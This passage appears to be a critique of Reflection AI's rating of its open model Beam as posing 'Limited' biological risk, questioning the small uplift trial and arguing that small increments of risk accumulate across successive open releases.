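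Reflection AI reached a different conclusion about Beam, rating its biological risk as "Limited", its term for no material increase over comparable open models, and citing real-world barriers outside the model. Its trial of written plans supports this only weakly. Of the 20 participants, 17 scored zero, so neither AI model helped most novices much, but groups of ten are too small to rule out substantial help for a minority. Those barriers also include the handoffs that the trial left out. Counting these handoffs as protection assumes they would still stop someone with AI help, which nobody has tested.

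Reflection AI's other argument, that comparable models are already available, is stronger. If an attacker can download an equally useful model today, releasing another adds little. But small increases can accumulate if each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Ten releases that each raised an attacker's chance of success by 5 percent over the previous one would together raise it by 63 percent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).
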